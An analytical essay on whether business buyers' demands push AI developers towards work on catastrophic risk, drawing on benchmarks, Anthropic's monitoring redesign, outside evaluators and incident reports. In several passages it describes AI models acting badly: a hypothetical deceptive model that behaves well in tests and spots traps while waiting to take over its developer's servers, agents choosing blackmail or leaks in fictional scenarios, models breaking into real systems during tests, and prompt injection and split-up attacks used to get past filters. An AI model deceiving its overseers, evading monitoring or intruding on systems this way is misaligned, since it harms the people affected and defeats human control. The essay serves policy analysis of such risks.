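Isolating a hospital's data does almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, because a model that has never seen a patient's record can still help someone make a pathogen. Defending against malicious instructions does more. Hidden text in an email might make the hospital's agent forward records to a stranger, and the same trick might make a power company's agent shut down part of the grid, so training a model to ignore such text protects both.

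Privacy concerns have also helped produce a technique for removing weapons-related knowledge from AI models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a trained model, first gained traction because of privacy rules such as the EU's right to erasure. Researchers later used it to reduce a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and hacking almost to the level of random guessing, with little loss of ability elsewhere. But customers worried about privacy pay only for removing personal data, and removing one patient's details is a different problem from removing knowledge of virology.

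Of buyers' concerns, reliability probably overlaps most with work on catastrophic risk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. According to Delaney and colleagues, researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Buyers now pay for improvements to it whether or not they care about its original purpose. Work on unintended actions overlaps too, since an agent that deletes the wrong files and one that copies itself to another server both exceed their instructions.

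Work on false answers has limited overlap with work on catastrophic risk. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy from honesty, because a model that knows more can make fewer false statements and still lie when it has a reason to. A hospital that finds a wrong dose in a note has the same problem whether or not the model knew the right dose, but the difference matters a great deal to a developer trying to keep control of a model.

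Buyers who want to protect their brands help pay for safeguards that can serve several purposes. Kahn (2025) writes in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that many business customers find it harder to push Claude into explaining how to make a bioweapon, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. A retailer worried only about hate speech may therefore help pay for safeguards against bioweapons. But the retailer could instead solve its problem with a filter that blocks everything except questions about shopping, which would leave the underlying model unchanged.

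Concern about reputation can discourage safety research. To study deception, researchers sometimes build small deceptive models, known as "model organisms". Delaney and colleagues point out that publicising this work could alarm people without making clear that its purpose is to prevent harm. If a developer's product later caused harm, publicising the work could also make the developer look negligent in court for having known of the danger.

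### The argument for spillover

Dario Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses want. The argument behind this has four premises:

1. Buyers want AI systems that do what they are told.
2. The methods that achieve this also help keep more capable systems under control.
3. Buyers can tell better systems from worse ones.
4. Buyers pay more for the better ones.

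If all four are true, developers that compete for customers will also improve their methods of control. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei has similarly argued that Anthropic's way of competing can start a "race to the top" on safety.

Most buyers don't want perfect obedience, which matters for the first premise because a perfectly obedient system would obey a terrorist. A bank wants its chatbot to refuse a customer who asks for somebody else's balance, and to ignore instructions hidden in a document. It wants a system that obeys the right people within set limits, which is close to what a developer needs to stay in control. The premise is weaker for buyers who object to the limits, as the Pentagon did.

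The second premise is more doubtful, because human feedback works only when people can judge the output. A rater can tell whether a summary is good, but may not spot a deliberate flaw in 50,000 lines of code. Researchers have proposed methods for this problem, such as having two copies of a model argue while a person judges the debate. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques that were ready to use over speculative ones like debate, because the benefits would come sooner and be more likely.

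Buyers may be changing this, because they are giving agents work that they can't check themselves. A company that has an agent rewrite its payroll software would pay for a reliable way to find flaws in the new code, and the same method might help a developer supervise a model more capable than its staff. But the company would also pay for an agent that made fewer mistakes in the first place.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes nearly the opposite criticism, that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. If the two kinds of work compete for staff more than they overlap, buyers who press for fewer errors could draw researchers away from catastrophic risk. Published research doesn't yet suggest that this is happening. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which draws on 1,178 papers on safety and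 reliability, finds that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing before release.

### Safer, or only more capable?

A developer can satisfy many demands for safety by training a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this might happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the main pattern in its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on various safety tests.

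A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the two main US college entrance exams have a correlation of about 82%.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability | Related concern |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | Reliability |
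| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% | Reliability |
| Recognising what is ethical | 82% | Brand risk |
| Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20% | Reliability |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −28% to −43% | Brand risk |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% | Reliability |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% | None directly |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A buyer who demands a model that repeats fewer misconceptions could therefore get one from a developer that had done no safety work and had only trained a larger model. The larger model would probably also contain more knowledge about weapons, so the buyer's money could increase catastrophic risk.

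These correlations are weaker evidence against spillover than they may seem. More capable models make fewer mistakes, and some of the mistakes they avoid could be dangerous. The figures also compare different models, so they can't show how a given safety technique would change any one model. And the models date from 2024 or earlier, when none could do a day's work as an agent.

Results for newer models are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored models released in 2024 and 2025 on two knowledge tests. Models with higher scores tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 means identical rankings). Across 21 models, those with higher scores tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Extending the comparison to 40 models weakened this correlation to −0.16, but the data are too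 noisy to show whether the true relationship had changed.

Their results also suggest that developers can improve safety separately from capability. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Even among models with similar knowledge scores, safety varied considerably between developers, though the sample included only a few models from each. Companies have reason to want agents that don't leak their secrets, so ordinary buyer demand could reward developers for safety as well as for larger models.

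### What buyers can observe

Buyers can reward a safer model only if they can identify it, and published scores are a poor guide. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one common bias test correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias test that developers report for new commercial models. A buyer who compares those scores may be choosing the model that reasons better rather than the one that is less biased.

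Even an accurate test may not measure what the buyer assumes. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano was the best of 18 models at resisting malicious instructions hidden in data, scoring 0.94, but it scored only 0.42 on refusing or failing to carry out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had the top score on that second measure, 0.89, but scored 0.32 on hidden instructions. A hospital worried about leaks would choose GPT-4.1-nano, while someone worried about misuse might choose Llama. Llama's high score on harmful tasks may partly reflect an inability to do them, since the test counts a failed attempt as safe.

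In another of the tests, models have to pick out unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers.

Vendors add a further complication when they adapt a developer's model to their own product. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares 13 open models on five tests of harmful output. The rankings of the best and worst models stayed fairly stable across the tests, but those of models with extra training varied a lot. The hospital's vendor may well sell a model with extra training.

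Buyers are in a better position when they run their own trials. A bank can hide malicious instructions in 500 invoices and count how many its agent obeys, or measure how often the agent deletes the wrong files. The third premise is therefore reasonable for faults that appear in a buyer's own work, which are most of the faults buyers want fixed.

### A model that passes every test

Suppose a developer offers the hospital two models for its note-taking assistant. Both write equally good notes. The first is trustworthy, but the second pursues a goal of its own whenever the gain would be large and it expects to succeed, for example when it has a chance to take over the developer's servers. Delaney and colleagues compare this behaviour to Volkswagen's cars, which produced fewer emissions in official tests than on the road.

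The hospital tests each model on 10,000 notes, which would almost certainly expose an ordinary fault. A model that invented a drug once in every 1,000 notes would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing. But both of the hospital's models pass, because the second one has nothing to gain by misbehaving when it writes notes. If the hospital thought before the test that there was a 5% chance a model was of the second kind, it should still think the chance is 5% afterwards.

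The hospital could set traps, such as leaving fake passwords to its network where the model can find them. If the model recognised 90% of traps and fell for the rest, 100 traps would almost certainly catch it. If it recognised 99.9%, they would have only about a one in ten chance of catching it. The hospital also can't build a convincing copy of the developer's servers, which may be the only target the model would go after.

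A developer could do more by examining the model's internal workings for signs of deception, though such methods are still unreliable. It could also assume that the model is untrustworthy and limit the damage it could do, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. It can't rely on further training to remove deception. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that researchers had trained to deceive generally remained deceptive after safety training.

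Customers' tests give a developer no financial reason to do any of this work. The trustworthy model earns the same revenue as the other one, so if it cost $50 million more to produce, the developer could not recover the money by charging more. The developer might spend the money anyway, since its own servers are at risk.

Customers as a group see much more than one hospital does. Anthropic told Kahn that it had more than 300,000 business customers, and a deceptive model that misjudged its chances would probably be caught at one of them. If that customer reported the incident, the developer could lose sales at all of them. The risk of lost sales gives developers a reason to prevent clumsy deception. It does much less to protect against a model that waits for a large enough opportunity, because the first incident anyone notices might be the catastrophe.

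### Who gains from a lower risk

The fourth premise is that buyers pay for better systems. Kahn reports that most businesses will pay more for even slightly greater accuracy on essential tasks. Salesforce said its customers in finance and health care pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. But other companies in the article chose Claude for its abilities. Figma, which makes design software, liked the code Claude wrote, and Microsoft found it better with spreadsheets and presentations.

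None of this shows that buyers would pay to reduce catastrophic risk. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by richbc on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers may keep safety research secret partly because corporate customers value safety and reliability. A commenter replied that customers value only protection against everyday failures. The commenter accepted that customers might care about human extinction, but argued that they had little reason to care about one vendor's contribution to it, because all of humanity shares that risk. Companies give too little attention to their greenhouse gas emissions for the same reason.

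The arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose some safety work would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. The work would be worth $10 million a year to the world, but only $10 a year to a hospital that would bear a millionth of the losses. If the work cost $2 million a year and the developer had 300,000 customers like this hospital, each could pay $7 a year for a benefit worth $10. But a hospital that paid nothing would still get the benefit if the others paid, and if they didn't, its $7 wouldn't be enough to fund the work.

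A defender of the post replied that everyday and catastrophic failures are often hard to separate. A model that secretly used a company's computers for its own tasks would cost the company money, and this behavior might also be a sign of a much more dangerous tendency. A developer that could show its models don't do this would please customers and reduce catastrophic risk. The commenter agreed with the example, and had already accepted that customers would reward work that prevents both kinds of failure, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how much safety work prevents both.

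The commenter also asked why customers who really wanted to reduce catastrophic risk would reward a developer for doing safety research but not for publishing it, which would let rivals use it for free. Amodei's argument leaves out this drawback of spillover. If customers pay extra for the safest model, a developer has a reason to keep its best safety methods from competitors, whose models could also cause a catastrophe.

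Customers can also want something that increases the risk. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told a Stanford audience that safety and business had been "100% in alignment" until recently, according to McDowell (2026). Then Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of the danger of cyberattacks. By her account, customers said they believed in cyber defence but added, "I really want access to that model." Each customer would get the full benefit of using Mythos, while attacks by other users would mostly hurt someone else.

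### What buyers would have to demand

A demand that reached catastrophic risk would have to close off the easier ways of satisfying buyers.

| The demand would have to | Otherwise the developer could |
|---|---|
| Cover harm to outsiders from all the developer's models, including unreleased ones | Fix the product for this buyer and change nothing else |
| Set a standard that greater capability doesn't meet by itself | Train a larger model |
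| Rely on testers with full access whom the developer didn't choose | Pass with a model that behaves well only in customers' tests |
| Cost the developer more to refuse than to accept | Give up the sale |

Unreleased models matter because a developer can lose control of a model before selling it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test. A suitable standard would be stricter for more capable models, so a model that knew more virology would have to withstand more determined attempts to misuse it. Testers would need the model's training records, a version of it without filters, and a way to examine its internal workings. They might still miss a model that deceived them carefully enough, but they would have much better evidence than a hospital with 10,000 notes.

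The hospital's contract might require its vendor to use only models from developers that let an assessor chosen by buyers test every new model. The assessor would test whether the model helps with weapons or attempts to escape control. If the assessor found the safeguards too weak, the developer would have to restrict the model until it had fixed them. If the developer refused, the vendor would have 90 days to switch to another one.

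One hospital has little reason to ask for this. The vendor might charge more or decline to bid, and the hospital would get only a tiny share of the benefit. It also spends too little for its threat to leave to sway the developer. Suppose compliance costs the developer $20 million a year and half of what customers pay is profit. Complying would then lose the developer money unless customers who together spend at least $40 million a year would otherwise leave. A hospital that spends $60,000 can't make that threat alone, but 700 such hospitals could. They could agree that the requirement would take effect only once all 700 had signed, so that no hospital would give up a product for a demand that was bound to fail. They could also share the cost of the assessor.

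A national government has a stronger reason to act, because it is responsible for harm to everyone in the country. If its country would bear a quarter of the losses in the $10 trillion example, the safety work would be worth $2.5 million a year to it, enough to justify paying the full $2 million cost alone. It also already employs people who understand weapons.

The official who buys software for processing tax forms doesn't share that reason, because the tax office won't get credit for preventing an epidemic. Any requirement on catastrophic risk would have to come from above. The White House has already told every federal agency to require neutrality when it buys language models, and it could impose a condition on catastrophic risk in the same way. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can also use its buying power to remove limits a developer has set.

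## What developers have done under pressure from buyers

Buyers name inaccuracy as their biggest worry about AI. If developers respond strongly to what buyers want, their models should be guessing less.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to Stanford HAI, a model gains points for correct answers, loses points for wrong ones and loses nothing for declining. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and gives the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

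This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. For example, a model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a hallucination rate of 80%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 25%.

| Developer | Models in the AI Index 2026 | Models tested in autumn 2026 |
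|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 89% | GPT-6 Astra: 51%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Argon: 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 61% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |

The autumn figures for Google and Anthropic come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

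Guessing fell at all three companies, as expected if buyers' complaints had some effect. But OpenAI's guessing rate rose again between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the newer model still came second in the firm's overall ranking. Google's rate also rose slightly from Argon to Carbon. Anthropic's rate fell the least, even though the company depends heavily on business customers. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the pattern doesn't suggest that business demand was the main cause of the decline.

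The gap between 4% and 59% shows that a leading developer can make a model that rarely guesses. The others could probably do the same if they were willing to give up something else. They may have decided that customers prefer a guess to a refusal, which may be true of some. A programmer can run a guessed line of code to see whether it works, but a doctor may have no quick way to check a guessed dose.

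The test also asks models to answer from memory, while many businesses give them documents to work from. Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles, is a better guide for the hospital's note-taking assistant. The best 15 models in the AI Index did this 1.8% to 5.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% for the previous year's best. These figures give no sign of improvement, but they don't show that summaries got worse either, because the models were different.

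### What developers publish

Buyers can reward safer models more easily if developers all report results on the same tests. Stanford HAI checked which of nine well-known capability tests and nine safety and responsibility tests developers had reported for seven leading models, most of them from late 2025. The developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results and only 5 of the 63 safety and responsibility results. Three of those five were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

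Developers test for safety, but mostly with their own methods, so buyers can't compare the results. There are some decent reasons for this. For example, a fairness score that is useful for a hiring tool may mean nothing for a diagnostic one. Such reasons are weaker for jailbreaks, because nearly every buyer wants a model that resists them. Running one more public test costs very little compared with training a model, so developers would probably have supplied a jailbreak score if large customers had refused to buy without one. They may also have expected to score badly. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings under ordinary conditions, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it.

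Developers have also become less open by one broad measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The average can fall because the index adds less open companies or its criteria get stricter, so the drop doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive. But it would be surprising if buyers were pressing hard for disclosure.

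The longer documents that developers publish about safety answer different questions from the ones on a buyer's form. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), its report on testing that model, treats it as having reached the company's threshold for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers three routes to catastrophe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, these are misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical or biological weapons. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.)

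In the Risk Report, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own use. This is plausible because Anthropic gives its models work that no customer does. In its prospectus, it warns investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This matters a lot for anyone who hopes that customers will make AI safer, because a hospital can negotiate over what Claude does with patients' records but has no contract covering what Claude does inside Anthropic.

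### A safeguard that customers resisted

The clearest case of buyers changing a safeguard against serious misuse began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that it would keep all prompts to these models and their responses for 30 days, which would let its systems look for misuse spread over many requests. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

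Many businesses had negotiated "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic kept none of their data. The new rule overrode those agreements for the new models, and customers could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Microsoft reportedly told employees that its lawyers were reviewing the rule.

Anthropic had good reason to want the data, because a filter that checks requests one at a time may miss an attack split across several. A hacker can ask a model to list the computers on a network, then to write a script that tries passwords, then to help copy a database, and each request could come from an honest administrator. In September Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

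Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed away from the requirement after customers objected that they couldn't use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic had also lost ground to OpenAI, which, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, had introduced a policy in August that let customers store the data themselves. On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) credits more than 100 customers, in industries from banking to health care, with helping to develop it.

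The table shows what happened to the conversations of a customer with a zero-retention agreement.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the conversations | Can software look for patterns across requests? | Can the provider's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | Nobody | No | No |
| June rule | The provider, for 30 days | Yes | Yes, for safety reviews |
| Temporary exemption from September | Nobody | No | No |
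| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | No |

The new system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, and automated monitoring checks them there. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report for the customer's security team without including any of the conversation. An engineer at Cisco praised the system for keeping companies in control of their data "without abandoning frontier-model safety".

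This is a real improvement in safety over the arrangements before June. Customers also have their own reasons to want the monitoring, since it can reveal that someone has stolen their login details or that an agent has broken into a database nobody asked it to touch. It is one of the better examples of work that serves ordinary buyers while reducing a more serious danger.

However, the new system may be weaker than the June rule against a customer who is the attacker. A bank's security team will investigate an alert about a stolen account, but a criminal who set up a company to get access to Claude will ignore any alert. Anthropic's software may still detect a suspicious pattern, but none of its staff can read the conversation to check whether the alert was justified.

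The temporary exemption carries a more obvious risk, because eligible customers can use the most capable public models without monitoring across requests while they wait for the new system. Anthropic's *Covered models* limits the exemption to customers' own internal business applications, and filters still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic presumably chose customers it trusts, which reduces the danger, but a hacker could still steal one of their accounts.

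Anthropic imposed this safeguard, which buyers had not asked for. They objected on privacy grounds, and the two sides found a design that gave each most of what it wanted. The design took nearly three months to announce and almost three more to reach a public beta. A developer with fewer engineers, or a smaller lead over its competitors, might have dropped the monitoring.

### Whether customers leave after failures

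Buyers' behaviour after a scandal can show how much they care about safety, as long as they know about the failure and can switch to another vendor. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and produced antisemitic abuse shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Six days after the story broke, the US Defense Department announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it set for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had probably negotiated most of the agreement beforehand, so the timing shows only that the scandal wasn't bad enough to stop them.

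A buyer could also have had a sensible reason to choose Grok. In the AI Index, a later version had a hallucination rate of 22%, the lowest of 26 models. Grok's developer had suffered one of the industry's worst public embarrassments, but buyers say they care more about hallucination than reputation. A business that uses Grok to process its own invoices may not care what Grok once posted on social media.

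An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Any customer who renewed a contract with OpenAI that summer didn't know about the breach, so the renewal isn't evidence of whether they would have minded.

Anthropic's own failures are a somewhat better test because the company published them. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had got into other organisations' real computer systems in three separate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.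 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That was slow growth by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, suggests several reasons, including the data retention rule, models that users disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI, but not the break-ins. If this is right, customers punished Anthropic more for a safety measure that inconvenienced them than for four failures that harmed someone else. But this is one commentator's reading of a single quarter, and customers might reasonably have judged that a test without the usual safeguards revealed little about the product they were buying.

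Researchers with access to companies' spending records could better estimate the effect of a disclosure by comparing customers whose contracts came up for renewal in the month before it with those whose contracts came up in the month after. If 5% of the first group left and 9% of the second, the disclosure would probably explain most of the difference, as long as nothing else important changed in those weeks.

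### Safety ratings and market share

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D in the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic therefore shared the top grade and had the most business customers in that data, but this doesn't show that its safety rating affected its sales.

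This can't show that safety won the customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same letter grade, so the grade is unlikely to explain why one overtook the other. Anthropic was also selling coding tools that programmers liked, and the Pentagon dispute had put it in the news for weeks. Higher revenue could also lead to a better safety rating, because it lets a company hire more safety researchers. Ramp's customers may not be typical of businesses in general.

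Price may well matter more to buyers than safety ratings. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that businesses switching to cheaper models posed an "existential" danger to AI developers. A consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A finance chief who has just received that bill is unlikely to ask about the developer's grade from the Future of Life Institute.

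### What developers say safety costs them

Dario Amodei had argued that safety and business support each other, but in October 2026 he stressed the commercial cost of safety. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies and had questioned whether Anthropic still lived up to its stated values. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, which lists things Anthropic had done in the past year that were "very costly to us commercially". They include strict filters on questions about biology, the delayed release of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei also said Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

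Both positions can be true, because they may concern different kinds of safety work. But if the biology filters lose sales, Anthropic must have built them for some reason other than to win customers. This is fairly good evidence that a developer will work on catastrophic risk without demand from buyers. It would be better evidence if Amodei had said how much business the filters lost, since he was defending the company's record and had a strong reason to emphasise its sacrifices. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several of the cases circumstances forced Anthropic to act as it did.

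Calvin's list supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had dropped a promise from its safety policy to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about a model's risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. A company could keep such a promise if its customers would wait during a pause, so dropping it suggests that Anthropic didn't expect its customers to wait.

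Anthropic repeated some of these concerns to investors when it filed to sell shares on 26 October. It warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster, Nolan reports. It also warned that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks the risks are.

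Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This gives its directors some legal room to fund safety work that customers won't pay for, but doesn't require them to spend a particular amount.

### Who the outside evaluators are for

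In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can see far more than an auditor who checks a company's policies for a certificate, and they look for problems much closer to catastrophic risk.

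Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives public accountability as the main reason for working with independent evaluators. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors. The public and the government are therefore the most likely audiences. Anthropic's own safety researchers may also have wanted the evaluators, and the company has reason to listen to them because it competes to hire such people.

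Customers seem to have had less influence on Anthropic's use of outside evaluators than on its monitoring. When Anthropic redesigned its monitoring for customers, it announced how many had taken part and from which industries. Its announcement about the evaluators did not describe customer involvement that way, although one of them is Accenture, a consultancy that would reassure many large companies. Outside reviews also began well before the autumn. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside those companies, which few buyers had asked about.

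METR has been willing to criticise its hosts. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the August report that the risk was probably low, but said the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. METR wrote the second review before it had its new access, and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything.

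The new access has already produced findings that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

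METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Withholding it protects Anthropic's business, but is also reasonable on safety grounds for anyone who worries about a race. METR could at least tell readers which of its conclusions depended on the missing material. A buyer learns less than that from a vendor that calls its accuracy figures proprietary.

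A buyer who reads these reviews now learns that one developer's arguments have weaknesses, but not whether its competitors' arguments are any better. A hospital could make some use of the reviews if METR examined several developers in the same way and published comparable results, which its agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI make possible.

METR's October review also gives a reason to doubt that ordinary demand will keep the risk low. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of safeguards or training. Customers pay developers to make models more capable, so each successful new product weakens METR's main reason.
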